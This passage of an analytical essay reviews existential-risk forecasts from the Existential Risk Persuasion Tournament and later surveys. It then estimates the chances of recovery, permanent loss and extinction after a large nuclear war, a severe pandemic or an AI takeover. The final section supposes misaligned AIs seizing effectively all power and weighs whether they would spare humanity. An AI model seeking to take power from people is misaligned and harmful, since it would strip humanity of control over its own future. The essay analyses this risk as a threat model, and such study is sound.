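The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked about catastrophe and extinction separately, which makes it more useful here. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. The 169 participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other.

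A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died within it. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left, which is slightly broader than the death of every human being.

The table gives median forecasts for 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the nuclear figures from the Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, the disease figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The last column divides the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast, giving a rough measure of how often each group expects a catastrophe to end in extinction.

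| Hazard | Forecasters | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction / catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Engineered pathogens | Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
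| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Natural pathogens | Biorisk experts | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| Any cause | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. On nuclear war, forecasters pointed out that most targets are in the northern hemisphere and that some people live on remote islands or in the Arctic. Some made a similar point about AI, saying it would have little reason to go to the effort of hunting down isolated people. Others replied that AIs might use up the resources people need, or kill people while fighting each other.

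The ratios are approximate, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other. The 33% for engineered pathogens is the least reliable, since only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey. The superforecasters' extinction figures for the separate hazards, including natural disasters, add up to about 0.47%, less than half their 1% estimate for extinction from all causes. They may have been allowing for unlisted dangers, but medians would not necessarily add up even if they weren't.

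A bloodless and permanent takeover would count as neither catastrophe nor extinction in the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, involved 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, and used a wider definition that included very low well-being. That definition is closer to existential catastrophe, but it means the results are not directly comparable with the tournament's figures for extinction.

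### How far to trust the forecasters

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that experts and superforecasters argued for four months, with prizes for persuading others, but neither group materially changed the other's views. The experts were not a random sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

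Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the format people use to state them. In a parallel survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered the estimates of extinction by six orders of magnitude. One employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought the effect on tournament participants was probably smaller, but added that researchers have studied low-probability forecasts very little.

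By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the shorter-term questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to an AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and one did so that month. But accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the results don't show whose extinction estimates to prefer.

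It does give a reason to think the superforecasters' AI figures were too low by their own standards. During the tournament, those who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100. Asked in the survey to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070, they put human extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' figure for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%. A superforecaster who now expects such AI much sooner should presumably move towards the higher figure.

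The most recent forecasts are conditional on the speed of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave AI a 2% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Rapid progress means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that deadly from any cause at 15%.

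The new forecasts use the tournament's threshold for catastrophe, but the published highlights give no figure for extinction. Applying the AI experts' earlier ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk, 25%, to the new 10% forecast for catastrophe would give a 2.5% risk of extinction. That assumes the ratio stays the same when progress is rapid, but it might well rise, since a more capable AI could more easily reach the last survivors.

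### A large nuclear war

Suppose a nuclear war has killed more than a tenth of humanity. The harm is worldwide and comes mostly from hunger. Even the worst case in the famine model leaves about a billion people alive, so we need not ask about successors. The superforecasters' ratio suggests a 2% chance of extinction. That looks high with so many survivors, but it leaves room for unforeseen harm.

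The survivors could probably farm again, and how fast they regained industry would depend on whether any region had kept it. Suppose there is an even chance that some region does, in which case the world recovers within a few centuries, with negligible risk of extinction meanwhile. Otherwise recovery takes 5,000 years, and a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 gives a 5.6% chance of dying out first. This adds 0.98 × 0.5 × 5.6%, or 2.7 percentage points, to e, bringing it to nearly 5%.

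People would still control their own future, and no rival would be competing for their land. The soot would fall out of the sky within years. A permanent loss would therefore need a further cause, such as repeated collapse or a regime that nobody could remove. Setting l at 5% to account for such causes gives about a 90% chance of recovery, 5% of permanent loss and 5% of extinction.

To find the overall risk, an assessor has to multiply by the chance of a war this large, using a forecast with the same threshold. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, but set its threshold at 10 million deaths, while 10% of humanity is about 800 million people. The tournament superforecasters' 4% forecast does use the 10% threshold, and gives about a 0.2% chance of extinction.

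### A severe pandemic

Suppose a disease has killed more than a tenth of humanity. Tournament forecasters judged each step up in severity much less likely than the last. For natural diseases, the superforecasters' median probabilities were 3.63% for one that kills over 1% of people within five years, 1% for one that kills over 10%, and 0.0018% for extinction. Many survivors would be isolated or immune, and the disease would leave buildings, machines and books intact, so rebuilding would be easier than after a war.

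What could make the loss permanent is a disease that doesn't fade as its victims become scarce. Suppose there is a 95% chance that it fades, with a 0.5% chance of extinction and a 2% chance of permanent loss. In the other 5% of cases it persists in soil and water, as some biologists fear mirror bacteria would, and each of those chances is 30%. The totals are

Extinction = 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 30% = 2%

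Permanent loss = 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3%

That leaves about a 95% chance of recovery. Three quarters of the extinction risk comes from the one case in twenty where the hazard persists, so an assessor who learns more about the germ should be ready to revise the estimate substantially. A deliberate attacker who kept releasing new diseases would also change the estimate. Without such an attacker, people would keep control of their future and of the land they need.

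### An AI takeover

In the last case, misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power. The harm is worldwide even if nobody has died. Without evidence that the AIs would be worthy successors, human extinction would count as an existential catastrophe too. Even if survivors could rebuild factories, that would hardly matter while the AIs decided who could use them.

An AI takeover means, by definition, that people have lost control. They might regain it if the AIs could not maintain themselves, but AIs able to take over would probably have prepared for that. A 5% chance of recovery seems generous enough.

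Whether the AIs would leave people enough to live on depends mostly on whether they have any motive to do so. They would probably want land and energy, but sparing people would take only a tiny share of their eventual resources. Greenblatt's 85% includes compensation from distant civilisations, which nobody should count on. Lowering it to 70% gives the 35% chance of extinction in the first row of the table above. That leaves 60% for survival with permanent loss, though some of those futures might be good enough that people would dispute calling them a loss.

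| If this happens | Recoverable | Permanent loss | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills over 10% | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Pandemic that kills over 10% | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| AI takeover | 5% | 60% | 35% |

The figures for a takeover are by far the least certain. If the chance of a motive were 50%, the chance of extinction would be about 51%, and a reader who agreed with Yudkowsky and Soares would put it above 95%. But even if the chance of extinction were only 10%, a takeover would still be far more likely than the other two disasters to be permanent, because the survivors would have to win back control from the AIs.
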